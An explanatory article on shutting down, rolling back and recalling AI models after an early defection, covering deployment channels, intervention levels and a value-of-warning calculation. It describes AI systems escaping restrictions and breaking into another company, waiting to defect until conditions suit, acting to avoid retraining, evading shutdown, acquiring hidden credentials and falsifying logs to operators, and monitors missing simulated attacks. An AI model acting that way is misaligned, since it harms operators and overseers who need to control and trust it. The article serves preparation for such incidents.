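# Shutdown, rollback and recall of AI models after an early defection

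## What do shutdown, rollback and recall of an AI model mean?

Shutdown, rollback and recall are ways of taking an artificial intelligence (AI) model out of use after its developer has released it. A shutdown stops the running copies. A rollback replaces the model with an earlier version, and a recall withdraws the copies that customers and business partners already hold. Other industries have similar devices, such as emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors, circuit breakers in stock markets and failsafes in lifts, as O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections*, a plan for responding to incidents with advanced AI models.

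In 2026 the subject moved from specialist papers into politics. OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its internal models had got past its restrictions, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. Two days later two members of the US Congress introduced a bill on AI "kill switches", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Journalists and lawmakers use that phrase for almost any emergency stop, from blocking one account to cutting the power to a data centre. Those two actions require different people and leave very different systems running.

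These measures are hardest to apply when a model turns against the people who operate it. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing this and very little about what to do afterwards. If one copy of the model turns before the others, people may have a chance to act, provided they can still withdraw the model.

### Where one model runs

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, a very large file of numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model. Each running copy is called an instance. A popular model has many instances running at once, all with identical weights, but they receive different inputs (such as requests, documents and tools) and choose each word partly at random. Stopping an instance leaves the file intact, and anyone with access to the file can start another.

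An agent is ordinary software, separate from the model, that sends the model a task, carries out the action the model proposes, reports the result back and repeats. The agent can run on a customer's server while the model runs in a distant data centre. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep agents, models and their supporting infrastructure separate where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

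One widely used model may be at work in six kinds of place:

- The developer's own products, such as a chat app. The developer controls the accounts and can close them.
- The developer's programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests. The weights stay with the developer, which can refuse a customer's requests but may not know who that customer's own users are.
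- Cloud resellers, such as Amazon's Bedrock platform. Here the customer manages access through the cloud company's controls, so a stop has to go through a third party.
- Customers' agents. The model's computation happens elsewhere, but the agent's memory, passwords and unfinished tasks are in the customer's hands.
- The developer's internal work, including research, coding and testing. No sales channel leads here, and the Hugging Face break-in started here.
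- Downloaded copies. Some developers publish their weights, which makes a model open-weight, and thieves or leakers can have the same effect. Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, warned that such systems may run on computers outside American control or jurisdiction, in remarks that appear in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*.

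O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep a record of who has access to a model and how, which partners hold the whole model, and where it runs. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a withdrawal is complete. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji explain in *AI Kill Switches* that someone could also intervene at several levels within each place a model runs, from a single chip to a network connection.

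### Why one copy's conduct bears on the rest

An early defection happens when an AI system acts against its operators in earnest, before other systems with the same fault do. "In earnest" excludes an agent that deletes a folder because it misread an instruction, and one that steals data because a thief told it to. Real cases can be hard to classify. The models in the July incident went outside the limits OpenAI had set, but, as Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* stresses, they did so during cybersecurity tests and with reduced safeguards.

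Every copy of a model runs on the same weights, so any copy in the same situation will act the same way with the same probability. One copy's misbehavior is therefore evidence about all of them, whereas a bank that catches one clerk embezzling learns little about the others. Suppose a fault leads a model to steal passwords in one of every million sessions that offer the opportunity. If the model handles three million such sessions a day, it will commit about three thefts a day, and the other sessions will look clean. Removing the copies that stole passwords would not fix the fault, because the other copies have it too.

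This inference is weaker for models that have less in common with the one that defected. A version that a customer has trained further still shares most of what the original learned. The previous release shares some of it, and a rival's model perhaps only the general method. O'Brien and colleagues allow for the widest case, in which a dangerous capability is likely to exist in most models above a certain size or of a certain design, so one company's discovery concerns the whole industry. The inference also depends on the cause of the defection. If an attacker planted an instruction in a document that the agent read, other copies are in danger where similar documents reach them. If a customer's staff gave the agent the wrong permissions, the problem may be mostly limited to that customer.

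After an early defection, people fear a correlated one, in which many AI systems turn against their operators at about the same time because they share a model, training or situation. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early statement of the idea, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. In his account, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence, and these behave well for as long as good behaviour is the best way to get it. Occasionally one fails openly. For example, an automated corporation might run off with the money. People understand the danger in general terms, but they cannot measure it and the remedies are expensive, so they may not "muster up a response until we have a clear warning shot". Christiano adds that a society good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized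 one that could serve as that warning.

On this account, the world eventually could no longer recover from what he calls a correlated automation failure. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes a few automated systems malfunction. Their failure worsens the shock, which causes more systems to fail, and those that were seeking influence no longer gain anything by behaving well.

In Christiano's story, the correlation comes from incentives that change for many systems at once and from shocks that spread between them, not from shared weights. One commenter on the essay objected to this step, arguing that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so should police one another. All the world's leaders could in principle stage coups on the same day, the commenter noted, but they do not. Another commenter answered with China's warlord era, when many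 military commanders seized power without any strong pact among them. The objection seems good for a world of many different systems, but it is much weaker for a million instances of one model. Those instances need no pact, because weights that lead one to defect in a given situation will tend to lead the others to defect there too. For the same reason, a single early defection is evidence about how the other instances would behave.

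### Six measures

| Measure | Definition | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limiting how much or how fast people may use a model, without stopping it | The rate of use |
| Shutdown | Stopping the running instances of a model | Instances |
| Withdrawal | Ending access to a model through the channels that supply it | Supply |
| Suspension | A shutdown or withdrawal that those who order it intend to be temporary | Instances or supply, for a time |
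| Recall | Withdrawal that also disables copies already with customers, cloud hosts or partners | Supply, and copies already supplied |
| Rollback | Replacing a model with an earlier version | Which version does the work |

Other writers use these terms differently. O'Brien and colleagues use "shutdown" for four things: pulling a model from the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, destroying it, and banning its re-release until independent reviewers approve. The first is a withdrawal, which in their scheme can also cover earlier versions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill from July, includes throttling, suspension, shutdown and a move to an earlier version among its possible measures but defines none of them.

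The European Union's AI Act defines recall and withdrawal, but not shutdown or rollback. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a recall as any measure meant to return an AI system from its deployers to its provider, take it out of service or stop deployers from using it. Deployers are those who use a system under their own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The amended *Article 3* of 2026 has the same wording for both.

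"Withdrawal" and "recall" are terms for physical goods. A withdrawal takes toasters off shop shelves, and a recall gets them back from people who already have them. This distinction doesn't work for a model that customers reach over the internet, because the developer supplies it again with every request. Closing the programming interface both prevents further supply and disables the use of something customers already had, so it is a withdrawal and a recall at once. "Return" makes even less sense, since customers of a hosted model have nothing to send back, and a customer who holds the weights can return the file and keep a copy. A hobbyist running a downloaded model at home is not a deployer, which appears to put that copy outside the definition of recall.

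A more serious mismatch is that both definitions concern an AI *system*. Article 3 separately defines a general-purpose AI *model*, which other companies can build into their own systems, but it doesn't define recalling or withdrawing one. A bank's agent and a law firm's research tool may be separate systems that use the same model. Taking one out of service leaves the other running, even though after an early defection the suspected fault is in the model they share.

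### One bank, six measures

In an invented case, a bank has an agent that reconciles accounts overnight. The agent runs on the bank's servers and calls a model hosted by a cloud reseller. At two in the morning, the bank's monitoring software raises an alarm because the agent has copied the payment system's login keys, which it does not need for its task, to a storage account outside the bank. Thousands of other firms have agents that use the same model.

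The bank can stop its own agent straight away. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. But Gulf News notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system. The bank's actions also don't affect the model at other firms, where the developer has to act.

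Throttling is the developer's mildest option. The developer caps the number of requests per hour, which slows any attack that needs thousands of steps, but copying a key may take only one step. Developers may also exempt customers whose work is essential, as in one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues where the cap spares approved users such as emergency services and energy firms. If a bank were on that list, its agent would not be slowed.

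In a shutdown, the developer and the reseller stop every instance they run. This ends all sessions in progress, including any in which another firm's agent is partway through the same theft. If the channels stay open, though, the next customer request starts a new instance from the same weights.

Withdrawal closes that gap, because the app, the programming interface and the reseller all reject requests for the model. Something similar happened in June 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and because the company could not check nationality at scale, everyone in effect lost access. In the bank's case, a withdrawal would not stop the developer's internal use of the model, or remove the agent software or any copies of the weights outside the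 sales channels. If the bank had set its agent to switch to a competitor's model during an outage, the agent might keep running, with its notes and any access the bank had not yet revoked.

A suspension stops whatever the shutdown or withdrawal would have stopped, but service is meant to return. The agent's memory and task queue are still on the bank's servers, so it may then pick up where it left off. Someone therefore has to decide what conditions must be met before the model comes back.

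Recall matters once customers hold the weights themselves. If a second bank runs the model in its own data centre under licence, withdrawal does not affect its copy, but a recall does if the licence obliges the bank to delete that copy or the developer has a technical means of disabling it. A recall does not remove copies that strangers have downloaded, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that their measures are "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

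In a rollback, the developer switches every channel to the previous version, so customers can keep working and the version that defected stops answering. If the fault came from training that both versions share, the previous version has it too. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power, and the developer also holds back its earlier models until it knows whether they can do the same.

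None of the six gets the keys back. The bank still has to change them, find out who used them and try to reverse any payments.

### Five steps of a response

Every measure involves five steps. People detect the conduct, then diagnose it by finding its cause and the other copies it is likely to affect. Someone decides on a measure, others carry it out everywhere the model runs, and somebody verifies that the activity has stopped. Published frameworks divide the work differently. O'Brien and colleagues use four stages, from preparation to recovery. Feldgoise and colleagues ask where the incident originates, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who owns that mechanism, and how anyone will check the result.

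The response succeeds only if all five steps work, so their probabilities multiply. If each step has a 90% chance of working, given that the earlier ones did, the whole response has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance. If any one step cannot work, the response fails, however reliable the other four are.

Detection is already unreliable. Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 of the 40 every time. These were test attacks, so the figures don't estimate how much ordinary misconduct goes unseen. Detection can also be slow. In the hijacking scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, 15% of answers are unrelated to the question during the first hour, rising to 30% over the second, and an automatic limit trips when customers mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But people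 see only about a tenth of the bad answers, and software uses the rest. If the limit counts all answers, complaints can reach at most 1.5% in the first hour, and the limit trips only near the end of the second.

Diagnosis fails when people settle on the wrong cause. If the bank blames an outside hacker, it will change its passwords and tell nobody, and the developer will never learn that its model was responsible. Decisions stall when the people with authority can't be reached. In the same hijacking scenario, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the response works because a written plan lets the team leader on duty order the shutdown alone. Execution can fail when it is unclear who should carry out the shutdown. IT Brew asks whether that would be the vendor or the customer's head of IT when AI is built into a business's software.

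Verification is the easiest step to skip, because a partial stop can look the same to operators as a complete one. Gulf News warns that a dashboard can show no activity while connected services are still carrying out earlier instructions. Under the House bill, a company that received an order would have to confirm that it had complied, and the Department of Homeland Security would then have to check this through an audit, data from the running systems or a site inspection.

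## What is an early warning worth without a prepared response?

An early defection helps people only if they do something about it in time. Anyone who counts on such a warning relies on four premises:

1. Some copy of the model defects before the others do.
2. People recognise its conduct as a defection.
3. They can finish a response within the lead time, which runs from the warning to the point after which a response no longer works.
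4. The response reaches the copies that have not yet defected.

If any of these is false, the warning saves nothing.

### Whether one copy goes first

We should expect an early defection mainly because a model has so many chances to defect. Suppose again that a fault leads a model to defect in one of every million sessions. Over three million sessions, the chance of at least one defection is about 95%. A fault that causes defections at random in a popular model is therefore likely to show up early.

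That calculation assumes that sessions are independent. A model that holds back until some condition is met has no chance of defecting in any session before then, no matter how many sessions there are. Shared weights make one copy's defection evidence about the others, but they are a drawback here because weights that lead one copy to wait lead all copies to wait. Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which behave well for as long as it benefits them, would mostly wait.

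Early defections are more likely when a model misjudges its chances of success or stands to lose something by waiting. For example, a model whose developer will retrain it in a few months may lose its goals, so it has a reason to act before it is ready. Early defections are less likely if the trigger for defecting is an outside event that reaches every copy of the model within the same hour.

### Recognising a defection

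A real defection may not look like one, and waiting for clearer evidence leaves less time to act on it. In *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one contributor suggests that people would be convinced if they caught a model copying out its own weights. The contributor warns that this might happen too late, because a model able to do it could already have caused a catastrophe some other way, and that some cases would look benign. For instance, an agent asked to back up a server might copy a folder that happens to contain the weights.

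Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) compares this problem to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which a patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up, because the brain no longer receives information about the body's position. Wiener wrote that ataxia can be as much of a deprivation as paralysis. A developer that can switch its model off within a minute but can't see what the model is doing is like the patient with ataxia, while one with excellent monitoring but no way to withdraw the model is like a patient who is paralyzed.

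His everyday example was a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This happens slowly, and the owner could have stopped the machines on any day, but he didn't know he needed to.

Current AI monitoring has some of this blindness, as Anthropic's tests with simulated attacks showed.

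### Finishing in time

Wiener thought that the difference in speed between people and machines was one of the chief dangers of machines that learn. When a machine handles its data faster than its operators can follow, he warned, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who sets a broom to carrying water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the right charm, he might have drowned before finding it, even though it was there.

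Wiener concluded that if a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to interrupt, its makers had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. They have to rely on prevention. Even a prepared shutdown doesn't help if the warning comes too late for the fastest possible response.

Wiener was writing about machines that follow their instructions too literally, at a time when learning machines played checkers. His point about timing holds regardless of why a machine behaves as it does, but it doesn't prove that the lead time before a correlated defection would be short. An agent can copy a password in a second, but a suitable occasion for a general defection might not arise for months.

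If the lead time averages ten days and is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has already lasted, a response that takes D days finishes in time with probability e^(−D/10). That probability is 82% for a response that takes two days, 50% for one week and 10% for 23 days. An organisation that needs three weeks to work out who is in charge could lose most of the value of its warning even if its off switch works.

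### Reaching the other copies

A response may stop only some of the other copies, and its value then depends on how the harm grows with the number left running. If the harm is proportional to that number, stopping 80% of the copies prevents 80% of the harm. If a few thousand copies can do all the harm, stopping 80% of several million prevents almost none of it.

A partial shutdown is probably worth more against widespread misconduct than against a single large attack. The amount stolen from customers grows roughly with the number of copies stealing, so stopping some of them reduces the theft. The damage from an attack on one power grid may not grow this way, because additional copies add little once a few have got in.

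### Information that changes no decision

Decision theory has a standard way to value a warning, which Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* works through his main example, in which a construction company is bidding for a government contract. Bids are sealed and the lowest wins. The problem is to find how much the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid.

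Suppose, for example, that the work would cost the company $10 million and it plans to bid $12 million. If the spy reports that the lowest rival bid is $13 million, the company can raise its bid to just below that and earn almost $1 million more. If the rival bid is $11 million, the company can bid just below it and earn almost $1 million on a contract it would have lost. If the rival bid is $9 million, the company can't beat it without losing money, so the report is worth nothing. The report is also worth nothing if the company has already submitted a bid it can't change, because information can improve the result only by changing a decision.

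An organisation that receives a warning it can't act on is in the position of the company that has already submitted its bid.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces how researchers have measured this value. In 1959, Schlaifer used the expected gain in money from learning something before choosing. Howard used a buying price, the most a person should pay to learn it. Under either measure, the value is the most it makes sense to spend on finding out, including on monitoring AI.

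### The value of a warning

Six quantities are enough for a simple calculation. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate the real risk.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| h | Chance, before any warning, that a correlated defection is coming | 0.10 |
| s | Chance of a warning if one is coming | 0.5 |
| f | Chance of a warning if none is coming (the false-alarm rate) | 0.05 |
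| r | Chance that the response works | 0.8 or 0.1 |
| L | Loss from a correlated defection | 100 |
| C | Cost of a shutdown | 2 or 10 |

The four premises determine s, the chance of a warning, and r, the chance that the response works. A warning requires a copy to defect first and people to recognise the defection. If each has a 70% chance, s is about 0.5. To work, the response must be quick enough and reach enough copies. If each has a 90% chance, r is about 0.8.

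A warning can come about in two ways. With probability h·s, a correlated defection is coming and people get a warning of it. With probability (1 − h)·f, the warning is false, perhaps because people misread a bug or because one copy defected and the rest never would have. If people shut the model down after every warning, they save r·L on average when the warning is true, and they pay C whether it is true or not. If shutting down after a warning would cost more than it saves, they can ignore the warning, and then it is worth nothing. The value of a warning is therefore

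**the larger of 0 and h·s·r·L − (h·s + (1 − h)·f)·C.**

In the example, the chance of a true warning is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the chance of a false one is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. After a warning, the chance that a correlated defection will follow rises from 0.10 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 0.53.

Suppose people have prepared, so that r = 0.8 and C = 2. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4, the expected cost of shutdowns is 0.095 × 2 = 0.19, and the warning is worth 3.81. Without preparation, r might be 0.1 and C 10. The expected saving is then 0.5 and the expected cost 0.95. Because the cost of acting exceeds the saving, the warning is worth nothing, even though it is just as credible as in the first case.

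| | Shutdown costs 2 | Shutdown costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Response works 80% of the time | 3.81 | 3.05 |
| Response works 10% of the time | 0.31 | 0 |

With these numbers, making the response more effective matters far more than reducing its cost. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.8 adds at least 3 to the value of the warning, while cutting the cost from 10 to 2 adds less than 1.

Better monitoring doesn't make up for a lack of preparation. Suppose a monitor always gave a warning before a correlated defection and never gave a false one. With r = 0.1 and C = 10, each shutdown by an unprepared organisation would save 10 on average and cost 10, so the monitor would be worth nothing. For a prepared organisation, the same monitor would raise the value of a warning from 3.81 to 7.8. A developer that spends its whole safety budget on detection may be buying information it can't use.

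### Why not shut the model down without a warning?

Weather forecasters have used a similar formula for decades, and their test is stricter in one respect. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, compares acting on warnings with never taking precautions and with always taking them. A forecast is useful only if acting on it does better than both.

The example with r = 0.8 and C = 2 fails that test. Shutting the model down at once, without waiting for a warning, would save 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 and cost 2, a gain of 6, which is more than 3.81. Even when no warning has come, the chance of a correlated defection is still about 5.5%, so a shutdown saves 4.4 on average, which is more than the cost of 2. By Howard's rule the warning is worthless, because the right decision is to shut down either way. The figure of 3.81 is correct only if nobody will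 shut the model down without a warning.

Probably nobody would shut the model down without a warning. After an incident, people can investigate and restart the model once they find the cause. With no incident, there is nothing to investigate and no obvious time to restart, so the shutdown could go on indefinitely and the loss would be much more than 2. If the loss from a shutdown is 10, shutting down without a warning loses 2 on average, while waiting for a warning gains 3.05. With r at 0.8, a warning has some value under the harder test whenever the loss from a shutdown is between about 4.4 and 42. Below that range people should stop the model even without a warning, and above it they shouldn't stop it even after one.

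### Rare disasters and false alarms

The result also depends heavily on h, the chance of a correlated defection. If h is 1% instead of 10%, with r = 0.8 and C = 10, most warnings are false and acting on them does more harm than it prevents, so the warning is worth nothing even to an organisation that has prepared. For the warning to have some value again, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to below about 3.5%, or to below about 0.35% if h were 0.1%.

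Stephenson finds the same pattern in general. As an event becomes rarer, false alarms weigh more in the expected loss and missed events weigh less. Forecasts also tend to lose skill as events get more extreme, so a warning system is only worth having if it issues warnings much less often than the events occur.

However, this applies to people who want to minimise their average loss. Stephenson also considers people who mainly want to avoid very bad outcomes. In his example, a hazard strikes one day in 30 on average, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. The average monthly loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but the risk of a very large monthly loss is lowest at 23%, so cautious people should accept many more false alarms. His losses build up over repeated, independent events, whereas a correlated defection might happen only once. For a single event, the simplest way to allow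 for caution is to make L larger. If the chance of a correlated defection is 1% and L is 1,000 instead of 100, the warning is again worth about 3.5.

People often tolerate fewer false alarms than they should. In the old fable, villagers stop responding to a boy who has twice raised a false alarm about a wolf. Roulston and Smith point out in *The boy who cried wolf* that these villagers would not accept a false-alarm rate of about 67%, which suggests they never compared the costs with the benefits. This rate is the share of warnings that are false, whereas f is the chance of a warning when nothing is coming. In the example with h = 0.10, 47% of warnings are false even though f is only 5%. If a shutdown works 80% of the time and costs 10, acting on a warning is worthwhile as long as the chance that it is true is above 12.5%, so a village with those costs should keep responding until about seven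 warnings in eight are false.

Roulston and Smith also study how compliance with warnings affects the value of a forecast. If the people in charge act on only half of the warnings, both the savings and the costs in the formula halve, and a warning worth 3.05 is worth about 1.5. A long run of false alarms over a year could lower compliance further.

### When the model reacts to the response

Unlike a storm, a model might change its behavior because someone has forecast it. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends Howard's theory to cases where one side's attempt to learn something can change what its competitors do. A model whose training data include accounts of earlier shutdowns could in principle take the likely response into account.

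If a model understands that people can shut it down quickly, s and r are not independent, because a copy gains less by defecting early and the model may wait longer. Suppose that preparation raises r from 0.4 to 0.8 but also halves s, the chance of a warning, from 0.5 to 0.25, while a shutdown costs 10. The value of a warning then rises from 1.05 to only 1.3, compared with 3.05 if the model had not reacted. But a reliable shutdown may also make a correlated defection less likely to succeed or less attractive, and the people who prepared it would gain from that even if no warning ever came. It is unclear which effect is larger. The possibility that preparation lowers s is a reason not to treat s as a fixed property of the monitoring.

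### Shutdowns that nobody prepared

The calculation above may undervalue an improvised response. People without a plan can still shut a model down, as the improvised withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed. If the loss from a shutdown is 10, acting on the warning in the example is worthwhile whenever r is above 0.19. An unprepared organisation with a 40% chance of success should therefore act, and its warning is worth 1.05.

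This objection is partly right, because a warning is worth less without preparation. But it is worth nothing only when the response's chance of success is low compared with its cost. If preparation doubles that chance and cuts the cost to 2, the warning's value rises from 1.05 to 3.81. Preparation is then worth the difference, 2.76, which is also the most it should cost over the period.

June's withdrawal is weak evidence that the chance of success would be high after a defection, because the model withdrawn then was not acting against its operators. An improvised response to a real defection would have to deal with stolen passwords and previously unknown copies, possibly while the model worked against the shutdown. The cost of a shutdown is also likely to rise as more work depends on a model, which raises the minimum chance of success that makes acting worthwhile. At a cost of 30, that minimum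 would be 57%.

### Warnings that change research and law

A warning might lead people to do more than shut a model down. Researchers might look for the cause, companies might change how they train models, and legislators might pass laws that arguments alone would not have persuaded them to pass. Under Howard's rule, these changed decisions give a warning value, but the formula leaves them out.

Suppose that after any warning people also start a slower programme of research and regulation, which costs 1 and has a 5% chance of preventing the loss. For the organisation that gains nothing from a shutdown, the warning is now worth 0.05 × 0.05 × 100 − 0.095 × 1, or about 0.16. This is small, but it would soon exceed the value of a poor shutdown if the programme had a higher chance of success.

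This objection still holds if the lead time is long. A law or a research programme takes months or years, so almost none would finish if the lead time averaged ten days. If years separate the early defection from the general one, the slow response could be the more important of the two. It could also include building the means to withdraw a model, so that people are ready for a second warning even though they could do little about the first.

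A warning can also lead people to make a worse decision. The formula never falls below zero because it assumes that people can ignore a useless warning, but after a frightening incident they may act on it anyway. If the unprepared organisation shuts its model down in response, with r = 0.1 and C = 10, it loses 0.45 on average, so it would have been better off without the warning. Exaggerating weak evidence to bring about a response makes such a shutdown more likely and the next warning harder to believe.

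### Incidents that look like bugs

People may also see a single incident as an ordinary software fault, especially if it happens during a test or causes little harm. The developer then fixes the fault and carries on. This lowers s in the formula. If people dismiss half of the true warnings and the false-alarm rate stays the same, a warning worth 3.81 falls in value to 1.86.

Preparation reduces how sure people need to be before shutting a model down, though it can't make an ambiguous incident clear. A shutdown makes sense when the chance of a correlated defection is above C / (r·L). That threshold is 2 / 80, or 2.5%, for the prepared organisation and 10 / 10, or 100%, for the unprepared one. Even if the unprepared organisation were certain, it would only break even by shutting the model down.

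A sceptic at the prepared organisation who initially saw a 1% chance of a correlated defection should raise that to about 9% after the warning. The sceptic would still think the incident was probably a bug, but 9% is well above the 2.5% threshold for a shutdown, so the sceptic and a more worried colleague should both vote to shut the model down while someone investigates. If the loss from a shutdown is 10, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and the two will disagree about whether to shut the model down until they agree on what caused the incident. The objection is therefore strongest for models whose shutdown would cause large losses.

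## Can a model be switched off everywhere it runs?

A developer can switch off a model on the servers it controls, but once copies exist elsewhere, probably nobody can switch off all of them. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who considers a local shutdown "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, and a global one almost impossible.

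*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people must recognise the danger in time and be able to reach it and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Whether they can reach it, and how much damage stopping it causes, depends on where in the system they intervene.

### Eight places to intervene

Feldgoise and colleagues describe an emergency stop by its level in the system, who has technical control of that level, and what they can do there. The company in control may not be the model's developer, and each level allows both narrow and broad actions. For a model that customers reach over the internet, eight levels matter most.

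| Level | Who holds the control | A narrow action | A blunt action, and what else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and credentials | The customer, or whoever issued the credential | Revoke one agent's key | Close a company's account, which also stops its harmless agents |
| Programming interface | The developer or cloud reseller | Refuse one customer | Refuse all requests for the model, which stops every product built on it |
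| Model server | Whoever runs the server | End one session | Unload the weights everywhere, which ends all users' sessions |
| Network | The customer, the data-centre operator or internet providers | Block one address | Disconnect a site, which takes its other services offline |
| Cloud host | The cloud company | Stop one rented machine | Suspend a customer, which also stops its websites and databases |
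| Chip | The data-centre operator, or in some proposals a regulator | Disconnect one chip | Disable every chip of a type, which stops other models and scientific work |
| Data centre | The operator | Switch off one room | Close the site, which stops every other tenant |
| Power | The operator inside the building, the utility outside it | Cut one building's supply | Disconnect part of the grid, which blacks out the neighbours |

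Revoking credentials gives the most precise control, provided each agent has its own. In an interview with IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommended giving each agent an identity on a cloud platform such as Bedrock, so that a company can cut off one agent with the platform's existing controls. If twenty agents share a password, revoking it stops all twenty. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes an agent's identity and authorisations, from a soft stop, which removes its permissions or tools. After a soft stop, the bank's agent in the earlier example could still read accounts but not open the payment system.

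A developer can refuse some kinds of request at the programming interface and answer others. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as Perez recounts. Such filters suit known dangers that can be identified by subject. They would do little about a model that steals passwords while reconciling accounts, because the requests look like ordinary bookkeeping.

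Stopping a model server also ends sessions that have nothing to do with the incident, because one copy of the weights in the server's memory usually answers many customers at once. If the network is cut instead, the model keeps computing and can still affect anything inside the building. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) add in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that blocking every route out means reaching many private companies, and that any missed route is a problem.

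The victim of an attack can also block it, but this protects only that victim, and the owner of the attacking agents may still not know that it needs to stop them. In July, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents, according to Perez.

Colgan and colleagues put cutting the power last on their ladder of responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. They also doubt that it would work quickly, partly for legal reasons and partly because data centres have their own backup supply. In two recent events, on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Some new sites barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, whose main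 supply is on site. It also describes a small off-grid data centre in Virginia that ran on diesel generators when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours. An operator can switch off its own generators, but Colgan and colleagues are concerned with cases where the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised.

Narrow stops do less damage but require more knowledge. To revoke one key, someone has to know which agent is misbehaving and which key it uses. Feldgoise and colleagues say that when an agent has escaped without its deployer's knowledge, people may need a combination of broader stops and more coordination to carry them out.

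Records of past incidents suggest that the means to stop an AI system are often missing. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, nothing stopped the system. The missing element was mostly legal authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical ability to stop the system for physical harms and for agents. The 80% is a rough figure because language models did the classifying and the data include only reported incidents. The difference between the two groups makes sense, though, since a platform can always delete a faked video but nobody may have built a way to halt a particular robot.

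### Withdrawing a model, step by step

Perez also compared the safety frameworks of the leading developers and found that none provides for halting a model already in operation. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June shows that a company can cut off access through its own channels at short notice, but a full withdrawal has more steps. The sequence below is based on how hosted models and agents work, not on any company's published plan.

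The developer first blocks new requests by setting the gateway in front of the model servers to reject any that name the model. This also halts most customers' agents, because an agent sends a new request for each step of its task. The developer has to cancel jobs still waiting in a queue separately, since those have already passed the gateway.

Next, the developer ends the sessions still running. Some agents run on the developer's own machines and may call the model without going through the public gateway, so they need a separate command. Perez compares cutting sessions off with shutting down a chemical plant, where an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave two databases incomplete. In an ordinary withdrawal, it would be better to let such work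 finish. After a defection, the developer can't tell which sessions are harmless, and waiting gives the others time to act, so it should probably cut them all off and repair the databases afterwards.

Stopping the model does not cancel the credentials that its agents hold. These belong to customers or to the services that issued them, so the developer can only ask for them to be revoked. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives two reasons why revocation can be incomplete. An agent may create further agents to handle parts of its task, and a service may check an agent's permission only once, at the start, and keep relying on the stored answer after the customer has revoked access.

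The agencies recommend that services check permission at each use and that credentials expire when the job is done. Expiry helps most with forgotten credentials, because a key that lasts an hour stops working even if nobody remembers to revoke it. It helps less with keys that an agent has obtained for itself. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators, so customers also need to look for accounts and keys that aren't on any list.

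The fourth task is to stop copies at cloud companies and other partners. Where a reseller runs the model on its own machines, the developer's gateway has no effect, so the reseller has to block requests and end sessions itself. Private copies are harder to stop. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a model's weights, trains the model further for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. The licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the resulting agent or the hardware. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations while giving the firm false logs. The developer could switch off everything it operates without affecting the agent.

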